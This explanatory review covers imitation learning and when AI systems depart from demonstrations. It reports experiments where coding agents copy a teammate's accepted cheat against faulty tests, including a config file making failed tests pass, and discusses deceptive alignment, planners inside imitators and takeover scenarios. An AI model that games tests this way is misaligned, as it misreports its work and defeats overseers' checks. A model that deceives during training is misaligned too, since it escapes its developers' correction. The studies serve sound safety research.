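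The AI reviewer's results support the same conclusion. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another experiment, Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, with no sign that anyone had approved it, and the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Agents can evidently learn a method from an example without being given permission to use it, although the snippet had a far smaller effect than an accepted cheat in a team's record.

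Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid treats this as weaker evidence than the label experiments, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour.

Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they spoke up early enough. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note placed in the record itself, above the honest agent's code, instead of in the chat made almost no difference.

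### Which models resist

Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and so did two models whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen such a cheat. It plainly understood the task, so it probably could have worked out how to cheat.

Anthropic's models do not always resist bad examples better than OpenAI's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, whose results Vaid also discusses, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to fool a test program. They then showed these models' code to other models as a teammate's work on other tasks. One trick was to add a configuration file that made failed tests count as passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied this trick in 51% to 85% of its submissions,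 depending on how many examples it saw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. Claude Opus 5 copied it in 15% to 17%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2% to 4%.

The two studies used different models, tasks and cheats, and the details affected the results. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a cruder trick, which ended the test program early and made it report success, in only 15% to 19% of its submissions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looked like ordinary test equipment.

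They also point out that a low rate can mean that a model failed to recognise or carry out the trick. GPT-5.5 is a capable model, and it showed restraint on its first attempt. But after seeing the configuration-file examples, it used a hack in roughly 14% to 25% of cases when its first attempt failed and it received the test results. A test that stops at the first attempt would have missed these hacks.

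### Something to continue or something to consult

In all these experiments, the bad example was the same kind of work as the agent's own. Models also read harmful material that nobody intends them to imitate, such as a web page full of bad advice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way such material is presented changes its effect.

Researchers presented eight pieces of reckless advice, on either finance or extreme sports, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways. In the first, the advice appeared as demonstrations: each piece was the assistant's answer to a user's question, and the text ended with a space for the next answer. In the second, the same advice appeared as extracts from documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and counted how often the model's answers were harmful or otherwise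 badly misaligned with human values. The rate was less than 1% with the documents and 30 to 32 percentage points higher with the demonstrations. The gap was similar when the researchers left out every question related to finance, physical risk, medicine or crime.

Further tests showed that the harmful content and the instruction to continue it were both necessary. When Liu and colleagues told the model to keep up the style and attitude of the financial documents, the rate rose from zero to 68%. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

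The invitation did not work on every model or from every source. xAI's Grok 4.1 followed harmful answers that appeared as its own earlier replies but mostly ignored the same text when a software tool returned it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. A system message (a higher-priority instruction from the developer) that described the material as untrusted evidence cut Gemini's rate from 40–56% to zero.

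### A disposition that training can change

The models that resist bad examples probably owe much of that resistance to the training that follows imitation. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models with only their initial training on text are substantially less truthful than chat models of similar general ability. But when Hu and colleagues trained four open models by rewarding them for passing tests that were easy to fool, all four learned to cheat, even when their instructions prohibited it.

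Developers can therefore strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to depart from a bad example, but that tendency does not carry over reliably from one setting to another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the forbidden cheat in Vaid's experiments, yet it was among the five agents that wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. One plausible reason is that Vaid's instructions stated the rule and offered a way to stop and report the problem. The agents filling gaps in real software had no such rule, and programmers should normally follow a project's existing code.

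## Would it be safer never to depart?

Developers could aim for an exact copy of human behaviour instead of trying to make a system's departures reliable. The copy would repeat people's mistakes, but societies already have courts, insurance and safety rules to deal with those. They have much less protection against a machine that does something no person has ever done, and some researchers fear that an advanced AI system could cause human extinction.

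### The argument from human history

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not take control of humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

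Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with reinforcement learning for long-term planning, which pushes a system towards being as competent as possible. For many goals, the most competent plan might begin with taking control of resources that people would otherwise use. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict these long-term planners without placing the same burden on imitators. Their argument does not cover today's chatbots, which developers also train with rewards. It still does not apply when that training keeps a model close to an imitator, as in the systems that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

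The first premise is weaker than it looks because no human has ever had the means to control all of humanity, so we can learn little from history about how many people would do it if they could. The second premise is stronger, because anyone who chose extinction would die along with everyone they cared about. But a developer could run thousands of copies of an imitator at many times human speed, and together they might face choices that no demonstrator ever faced. Even a perfect imitator would then be only as safe as the person it imitates would have been with the same power.

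### A planner inside the imitator

Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer concern how a system might imitate. To predict an engineer's next action, it may have to do some of the engineer's reasoning, and a part of the system that reasons towards goals could start to pursue them at people's expense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made two arguments of this kind. In 2008 he argued that a system must decide what to pay attention to in order to predict well. Some part of the system must make those decisions with the aim of predicting accurately, and it could do that best by first taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. A model that covers only that calculation explains everything the part has experienced, and is simpler than one in which its decisions also affect the outside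 world. The part would therefore have no reason to plan for the outside world.

In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that a system able to simulate people planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A planning routine might work out which emails and payments would get computers manufactured, but no computers will be made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. An imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do.

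In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a planner with its own aims imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its aims once developers deploy the system. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning. In an imitator, they argue, the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" could do this equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the planner. They admit that this reply is not decisive, because it depends on how the network is built and on whether the planner and the imitating part share parameters.

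Two other objections depend on stranger circumstances. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere had broadcast its training data. Those beings could then influence our world by inserting well-timed errors. Cohen and Hutter answer that it is simpler to suppose that the data came directly from a world like ours. Christiano considered his own argument only possibly correct.

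In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined an AI system that concludes from its recent actions that it is a character in a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of their writing would not contain a working plan. This is a good reply to the fear of extinction, but a weaker one to concerns about smaller harms, since the experiments in the previous section showed some models adopting a harmful role from a few examples.

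### Copying people who plan

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised a related worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a system that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process, but probably not identical to it. People look only a certain distance ahead and often settle for a good enough result. The system might learn to plan without those limits, which could be dangerous.

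Cohen and Hutter reply that the limits of human planning are visible in the data. A person who wants to finish a paper may agonise over its wording for hours, but does not first seize control of the world to make sure nothing interferes. A model of people as unlimited planners would therefore repeatedly predict the wrong action, and training would correct it. The model might still fit the data if it treated people as unlimited planners in a few special contexts and as ordinary humans everywhere else, but that explanation would be needlessly complicated.

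This answers the worry best for a system that has finished learning from varied data. A half-trained network might learn to plan before it learns the limits that people put on their plans. Limited and unlimited planning might also lead to the same action in every recorded situation but different actions in a new one. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was, and suggested that small errors in imitation might do little harm or that developers could choose types of model that are unlikely to plan.

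### Asking when the models disagree

An imitator could also hand a choice back to the demonstrator when it is uncertain what a person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an algorithm that does this.

The algorithm starts with a large collection of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each one a weight, its probability of being correct. Whenever the demonstrator acts, models that predicted the action gain weight and the others lose it. At each step the algorithm ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α is 0.2, the algorithm keeps the first two and ignores the third, because the three weights add up to 1 and 0.1 is less than 0.2 times that total.

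The algorithm then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it, and uses whatever probability is left over to query the demonstrator:

π_imitator(a | h) = min π′(a | h), over the models π′ it has kept

θ(h) = 1 − Σ π_imitator(a | h), summed over all actions a

Here h is everything that has happened so far and θ is the probability of a query. Suppose one model of a driver predicts a full stop with probability 0.4 and a rolling stop with probability 0.6, while another predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator then stops fully with probability 0.4, rolls with probability 0.3 and asks the driver with probability 0.3. If a third plausible model gave rolling zero probability, the imitator would never roll without asking.

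Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent varies them at random to suit each client. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. At step 1,000 of one run, its plausible models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to a particular recommendation, so it made that recommendation on its own with the lowest of those probabilities, 11%.

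Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, none quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run. Clients needed a recommendation at about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

### What the theorem guarantees

The method depends on the true model of the demonstrator staying among the plausible ones. Cohen and colleagues proved that it always does so with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's weight at the start. They also proved a limit on queries:

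E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

E is the average over possible runs, the sum covers every step of an endless run, and |A| is the number of available actions. Because the sum is finite, queries must become rare, although they may never stop. A smaller α makes it more likely that the true model stays in the set but also permits more queries.

The main theorem concerns events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator made every choice. It sets an upper limit on the probability that such an event happens under the imitator while the true model is in the set. This limit falls towards zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. The theorem applies however bad the event is, from a broken vase to extinction. Earlier theory assumed a maximum possible loss, or a world that restarts after each attempt, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

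But the limit falls extremely slowly. For a run of 100 steps with two possible actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the formula gives a limit below 100% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is less than about one in 10⁹⁰⁰. There is also a chance of up to 10% that the true model drops out of the set, in which case the limit no longer applies. The theorem shows that this kind of caution can work in principle, but it gives no useful estimate of the risk from a real system. The algorithm may do far better than its guarantees. For the travel agent, the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 10⁵⁰ if all the models began with equal weight, but the imitator made fewer than 500 queries in a typical run.

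The proofs also assume that the collection of models includes an exact model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many settings. They also acknowledge that they cannot offer general guidance on estimating w, and developers need that estimate to choose α. The theorem about rare events also assumes that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to whether a person or the machine chose an action. A driver who stops watching the road because the car usually drives itself would violate this assumption.

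In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a discussion of the paper, Christiano questioned how many queries the method would need. He imagined a set of wrong models that behave well almost all the time, each set to cause trouble at a different moment. The imitator might have to query the demonstrator at every decision, and the number of queries would grow in proportion to 1/w. For a model of a real person, he thought w could be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

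Cohen replied that most wrong models would make mistakes early and quickly lose their weight. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a version that would need far fewer queries if the treacherous models did not start with far more weight than the true one. Christiano agreed that her version worked for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation. But he thought it quite possible that the treacherous models would outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

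He also doubted that waiting for an answer is always safe, because many systems might stop and wait at the same time. A self-driving car can usually wait for an answer at a stop sign, but not halfway through a swerve.

### Ordinary human harm

The argument from history and the theorem both concern things that people almost never do, but people roll through stop signs constantly. If every plausible model of a driver predicts a rolling stop with probability 0.6, Cohen and colleagues' imitator will roll through six times in ten without querying the demonstrator. It queries to resolve doubt about what the demonstrator would do, and the models already agree on that.

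An AI that imitates people could also copy their fraud, careless medicine and insecure code. People have started wars and carried out massacres, and an AI that imitates people who do such things could take part in them too. Copying may even make ordinary harm worse, because a single program can repeat one person's bad habit in millions of places at once. If the argument is right, strict imitation protects people from kinds of catastrophe that no human has caused, but it leaves the harms people already do to one another roughly unchanged.

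### When an exact copy is impossible

In his essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano grants that imitation has a safety advantage. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does it, which would rule out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way. He objects that machines and people have different abilities, so most machines cannot copy a person exactly, and the outcome then depends on how they approximate the person's behavior.

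He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Its behaviour never matches the person's if it always stacks slowly, but matches 5% of the time if it always knocks the pile over. By several common measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

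The user would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Departing from the demonstrations is both helpful and harmless here. Querying the demonstrator would not solve the problem, because Cohen and colleagues assume that the imitator can take any action the demonstrator can. Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation, for instance by having the robot pursue the goal that the person seemed to have. He recognises that maximisation has its own problems, and that imitation was appealing because it seemed to avoid them.

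The example of the robot that drops blocks weakens Cohen and Hutter's assumption that an advanced system will imitate well, because the copy that is closest by a numerical measure can still fail in the way that matters most to its user. It does not refute their argument, since a robot that drops blocks does not threaten humanity.

### The ability to keep learning

Even a safe imitator may be of limited use if it cannot do much more than its demonstrators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that pure imitation has many of the same safety benefits as its own proposal, which is to have a model predict what people would write under imagined conditions. But it says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter designed a cautious reinforcement learner for a similar reason in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires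 Conservatism* (2020). They hoped it would significantly outperform some of its human mentors, though beyond a toy case they had only informal arguments that it would.

An imitator can do somewhat better than its individual sources by averaging them and combining their knowledge, as the chess and fact-learning experiments showed. AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Cole Wyeth have debated whether imitation can also reproduce the way people master new subjects over months and years. Byrnes thinks it cannot, and that a plan relying on pure imitation would therefore give up too much capability. Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn as well.

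Byrnes set out his reasons in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) and the discussion that followed. He proposed training a language model only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicted that it could not solve hard problems that went beyond the books. The model's parameters stay fixed as it reads, so it has to interpret the books from scratch for every token it writes, whereas a student's brain changes as she studies, so a sentence that was meaningless in the first week makes sense in the tenth.

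Another participant answered that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that its stored calculations on earlier text could work much like changed parameters. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. A clear success would undermine his position, but a failure would show only that one kind of model could not learn this way.

The disagreement also affects safety. If developers have an imitator continue learning by another method, such as reinforcement learning, the argument from history may no longer apply to the result. In Byrnes's example, a Pac-Man program trained to copy players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it went on learning from its score. Wyeth answers that the later learning could also come from imitation, with the system learning new things as the person would have. If he is right, the safety argument might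 survive, but developers would need imitation methods that stay faithful over much longer periods than today's do.

### Wrongs that an earlier century accepted

In 1760, slavery was legal in all of Britain's American colonies, and most people with power accepted it. An AI system trained then to imitate the writing and conduct of its contemporaries would have helped to insure slave ships and write notices offering rewards for people who had escaped, and it would have seemed to work perfectly. People today probably accept some practices that later generations will condemn, and a faithful imitator trained now would continue them.

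A defender of imitation can reply that the same society contained people who opposed slavery. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against it in 1688, and Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. An imitator of the whole society would have copied the critics too. If it had also copied how people respond to arguments and testimony, it might have come to oppose slavery as the critics did.

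This reply works better for some imitators than for others. If 2% of the relevant text condemned slavery, a model sampling at a temperature of 1 would condemn it about 2% of the time, and at a low temperature almost never. A system trained only on the recorded actions of plantation overseers would have hardly any criticism to copy. To reproduce the reform, an imitator would have to copy a change of mind that took decades, which is the kind of slow learning that Byrnes and Wyeth disagree about.

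Querying living people would help if the imitator did it often enough. But Cohen and colleagues' algorithm queries people less often as its models' predictions converge, so in practice it might keep applying a view for some time after its demonstrators had abandoned it. The theory allows for people changing, provided one of the models already predicts how they will change.

An AI system built in 1760 would not necessarily have been better if it had been allowed to depart from its demonstrators. Its developers would have had to choose a standard for judging human behaviour, and many of them would have chosen one that treated enslaved people as property. A system that applied this standard could have classed the Quakers' protest against slavery as a mistake and left it out, whereas a strict imitator would have repeated it occasionally.

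## Which training methods take a learner beyond its demonstrators?

To go beyond its demonstrators, a learner needs some guide to better behaviour other than what they most often did. Researchers have tried several, including a ranking of attempts, a list of things that count against an action, the learner's own knowledge and a check on the final result. Any of these guides can be wrong, and the learner may then do worse than its demonstrators.

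### Ranking attempts

If a learner knows that one attempt was better than another, it can look for what set the better one apart and do more of that. T-REX, a 2019 method, did this with demonstrations already ranked from worst to best. But ranking demonstrations is tedious, and hard when they are of similar quality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking automatically.

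D-REX clones the demonstrator and then adds noise to the clone's actions. At each step, with probability ε, the program replaces the clone's action with a random one. At ε = 0.02 the clone behaves almost normally, and at ε = 1 it acts entirely at random. The researchers recorded runs at several noise levels and assumed that runs with less noise were better, so they could produce as many ranked runs as they wanted from a single demonstration.

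The next step is to find a reward function that agrees with the ranking. A neural network gives a number to each situation, and R(τ) is the total for a whole run τ. Training adjusts the network to reduce the ranking loss:

L = −(1/|P|) Σ log [ e^R(τⱼ) / (e^R(τᵢ) + e^R(τⱼ)) ]

P is the set of pairs in which run τⱼ had less noise than run τᵢ. If the network gives the cleaner run a total of 3 and the noisier run a total of 1, the fraction is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If the totals are swapped, the fraction is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13. The network therefore learns to reward whatever becomes less common as the noise increases and to penalise whatever becomes more common. It can ignore anything equally common at every noise level.

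Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to maximize the learned reward. This policy is not limited to the reward totals of the recorded runs, so it may exceed the best of them.

Brown and colleagues proved that a policy trained on a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrations on average if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total of true reward, d measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's, and e is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right-hand side. The demonstrator must therefore fall well short of the best possible performance, or the learned reward must be very accurate.

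The researchers tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were partly trained programs, not people. D-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. With the running robot, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and with the hopping robot, 2,072 compared with 1,168. These D-REX scores are from the best of three training runs, so a developer who trained only once could expect lower scores.

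In Pong, D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, although the best demonstration had won by 14. In Q\*bert, its score rose from 850 to 22,544 because the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Measured by score, this is a success, but a demonstrator who was trying to play the game properly might not see it that way.

D-REX depends on noise making behaviour worse. This held on average in the tests, but it need not hold for every part of a task. In the stop-sign records, drivers came to a full stop 38% of the time. If a cloned policy could only stop or roll through at a sign, choosing at random would make it stop 50% of the time. Full stops would therefore become more common as noise increased, and the learned reward would tend to penalise them. D-REX would still learn to avoid swerves and crashes, which noise also makes more common, but the final policy would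 probably make the drivers' shared error of rolling through more often than they did. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) likewise warn that automatic ranking can backfire when most of the demonstrations are very poor.

### Saying what counts as a cost

A developer may know that collisions are bad and speed is good without knowing how much speed is worth a given risk of collision. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) showed that this partial knowledge can be enough to improve on a demonstrator.

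Their method treats learning as a game between the learner, which chooses a policy, and an opponent, which chooses how much each measure matters. The learner wants to beat the demonstrator by as much as possible, and the opponent wants to prevent this:

v = max over policies ψ, min over weights w, of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

Here μ(ψ) lists the learner's expected total on each measure, and μ_E lists the demonstrator's. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and higher is better on every measure. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the measure where the learner has the smallest advantage. If the learner is ahead by 0.3 on speed and 0.1 on safety, for example, the opponent puts all the weight on safety and the learner's result is 0.1. The learner therefore tries to maximize its smallest advantage.

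The value of the game, v, is never negative, because for any weights the opponent might choose, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and by a classic theorem of game theory the learner loses nothing by choosing first. With enough demonstrations and computation, the learner will therefore almost certainly do about as well as the demonstrator or better, even though nobody knows the true weights.

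Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simple simulation of a three-lane highway. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. An earlier method that matched the demonstrator's totals reproduced both drivers' faults exactly, but the game-playing learner did not.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
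|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that watched the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner that watched the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner trained on the fast demonstrator drove less safely than the one trained without a demonstrator. Its objective was to do at least as well as the demonstrator on every measure, including speed, and matching that speed made some collisions hard to avoid. A demonstration can make a learner worse if the demonstrator is very good at something that matters little.

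The method also requires developers to specify which direction is better on each measure. If they are unsure, they can include both a measure and its opposite, such as speed and slowness. But any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so the value of the game is zero and the learner just imitates. Measures that developers leave out have no influence on the result.

### Beating every demonstration

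Doing better than the average demonstration is a modest goal when some demonstrations are careless. Ziebart and colleagues set the learner the harder goal of doing at least as well as every demonstration on every performance measure. Success would satisfy all the demonstrators, even if their priorities differed, provided they cared only about those measures and preferred a better score on each.

No single policy can usually manage this, so the learner instead minimises its subdominance, a penalty for falling short of a demonstration on any measure:

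subdom(x, d) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ · (fₖ(x) − fₖ(d)) + 1)

Here x is the learner's attempt, d is a demonstration, and fₖ is the cost on measure k. The slope αₖ sets how quickly the penalty grows. To avoid any penalty on a measure, the learner must beat the demonstration by at least 1/αₖ.

Suppose a learner landing a spacecraft is penalized for distance from the landing pad and for spin, and both slopes are 1. It lands with a distance of 2 and a spin of 3.5. Compared with a careful demonstration with a distance of 4 and a spin of 3, its distance penalty is zero, because 2 − 4 + 1 is negative, and its spin penalty is 3.5 − 3 + 1 = 1.5. Compared with a sloppy demonstration with a distance of 9 and a spin of 8, both penalties are zero.

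The sloppy demonstration therefore does not affect what the learner does next, whereas in ordinary imitation it would pull the learner towards sloppy landings. The learner improves by reducing its spin, the one respect in which a demonstration is still better.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on people moving a computer cursor to a target. Their method produced movements that were at least as good on every measure as 78% of the human demonstrations. The figure was 50% for an established method that tries to explain all the demonstrations as nearly optimal, and rose to 72% after the researchers removed some of the poor ones.

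In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) applied the same penalty to decisions about people, which they evaluated on errors and three kinds of unfairness between groups. Decisions cannot, in general, be perfectly fair by all three definitions, so the learner tried only to do better than the decisions it was given. Those came from a simulated decision-maker, and the learner outperformed them more often as the researchers added noise to them. The paper calls such results "superhuman", but a high score may partly reflect a careless demonstrator.

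A later version uses reinforcement learning to train the policy directly on the penalty. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the theory that people usually aim for an acceptable result instead of the best possible one. In a spacecraft-landing game, demonstrations from a partly trained program averaged 113 points, and the learner averaged 268.

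The researchers then collected landings from non-expert players using an Xbox controller. The players averaged 173 points and the learner 193, while a behavioural clone scored −75 and T-REX scored −569. This is rare evidence of a learner beating the average of real people's demonstrations, but the gain was small. The best human landing scored 303, and four other variants of the method scored below the players' average.

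On a different task, T-REX learned to balance a pole on a moving cart almost perfectly, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had. A learner that maximises a single score can easily make worse something that the score leaves out. Separate penalties for several measures make this less likely, as long as somebody has listed the right measures.

Subdominance still cannot remove a conflict between the measures. A driver who rolls through a stop sign saves time, while one who stops fully puts other people at less risk, and no policy can match the first on time and the second on safety. The learner must accept a penalty on one measure or the other. Its choice depends partly on the slopes, which training usually sets from the demonstrations, so the drivers' habits would help determine how much risk the learner takes to save a few seconds.

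### Rewarding curiosity

Another way to find better behaviour is to reward the learner for doing things the demonstrators did not do. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine an ordinary imitation reward with two bonuses. One encourages the learner to try actions and situations it has rarely met during training. The other is larger when a model trained on the demonstrations wrongly predicts what will happen next.

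In the simplest form of the method, the learner minimises its shortfall from the demonstrator minus λ times the total surprise, where λ sets the weight on surprise. Exact imitation is therefore no longer the best solution, even in theory. The method outperformed its demonstrators on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

Curiosity probably works well in games because a player who survives and makes progress keeps seeing new scenes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may lead a learner to pursue an objective that the demonstrations do not imply. On a real road, a crash might be the event that a model of ordinary driving predicts worst. The imitation reward discourages such behaviour, but a reward for surprise alone would not distinguish a crash from a useful discovery.

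### Trusting what the learner already knows

A large language model may know more about a subject than the people or programs that supply its training examples. Copying their answers faithfully would then make it worse. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a large model on a small model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

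The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, which makes it a competent but fallible teacher. They then train a large model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also train the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success, the performance gap recovered:

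PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, the gap between them is 20 percentage points. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of that gap, and one that is right 75% of the time would recover three quarters of it.

With ordinary training, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest teacher (the median over a set of language tasks). The student had evidently not copied every mistake, even though the training rewarded it for doing so. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, and the figure rose to nearly 80%. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the loss in this form, with λ here for the weight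 on the student's own answer:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(student, teacher's label) + λ · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student assigns the answer in question a high probability. The student's own answer is the one it currently favours. The weight λ starts at zero and grows during training, so the student first learns the task from its teacher and later relies more on its own answers.

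Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the student gives it a probability of 90%, and the teacher says "no". With λ = 0, the loss on this question is lowest when the student gives "yes" zero probability, so training teaches it the teacher's mistake. With λ = 0.75, the loss is lowest at 75%, so the student becomes a little less sure but still disagrees with the teacher. With λ = 0.25, the student's probability falls towards 25%. Once it drops below half, the student's own answer becomes "no" and the extra term starts to reinforce the mistake.

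The term made little difference, or made results worse, when the teacher and student were close in ability. The same was true on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones even after training on correct answers. In those cases the student's confidence was probably a poor sign that its answer was better than the teacher's.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight benefit from the confidence term when training small GPT-2 models on judgements of harmlessness. Small batches of training examples made the term unstable, so the test gave it a weight of just 0.2. A larger weight might have had more effect.

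A different change helped more consistently. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the logarithm of the student's probabilities, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and the paper swapped their roles. With the reversed loss, a nearly undecided teacher pushes the student very little in either direction, while a confident teacher pushes it strongly. The student can therefore rely on its own knowledge where its teacher is unsure, but it has little protection against a teacher that is confidently wrong.

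Neither loss checks whether the student is right. If the student has learned an imitative falsehood, such as that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the confidence term could help it keep that answer even when the teacher's label is correct. Human mistakes may also be harder for the student to reject than a small model's, because it has already been pretrained to predict what people write.

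### Rewarding correct results

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check an answer without knowing how to find it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Human demonstrations still shape the model's starting point, but training then rewards any attempt that passes the check, even one that barely resembles anything people wrote.

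A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts at each problem with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The reward rᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise, r̄ is the average reward for the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. Each correct attempt gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

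If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such problems often require a new way of reasoning.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which a model gets at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

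pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time (pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raised its pass@1 to 60% would hardly change its pass@256. A large gain at pass@256 would suggest that the model could now solve problems it previously had almost no chance of solving.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes evidence on both sides of whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning often caught up with models that had it when both were given many attempts, which suggests that the training mostly sharpened existing abilities. That year, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual operations but not how to combine them, and found that reinforcement learning could teach the models to do so.

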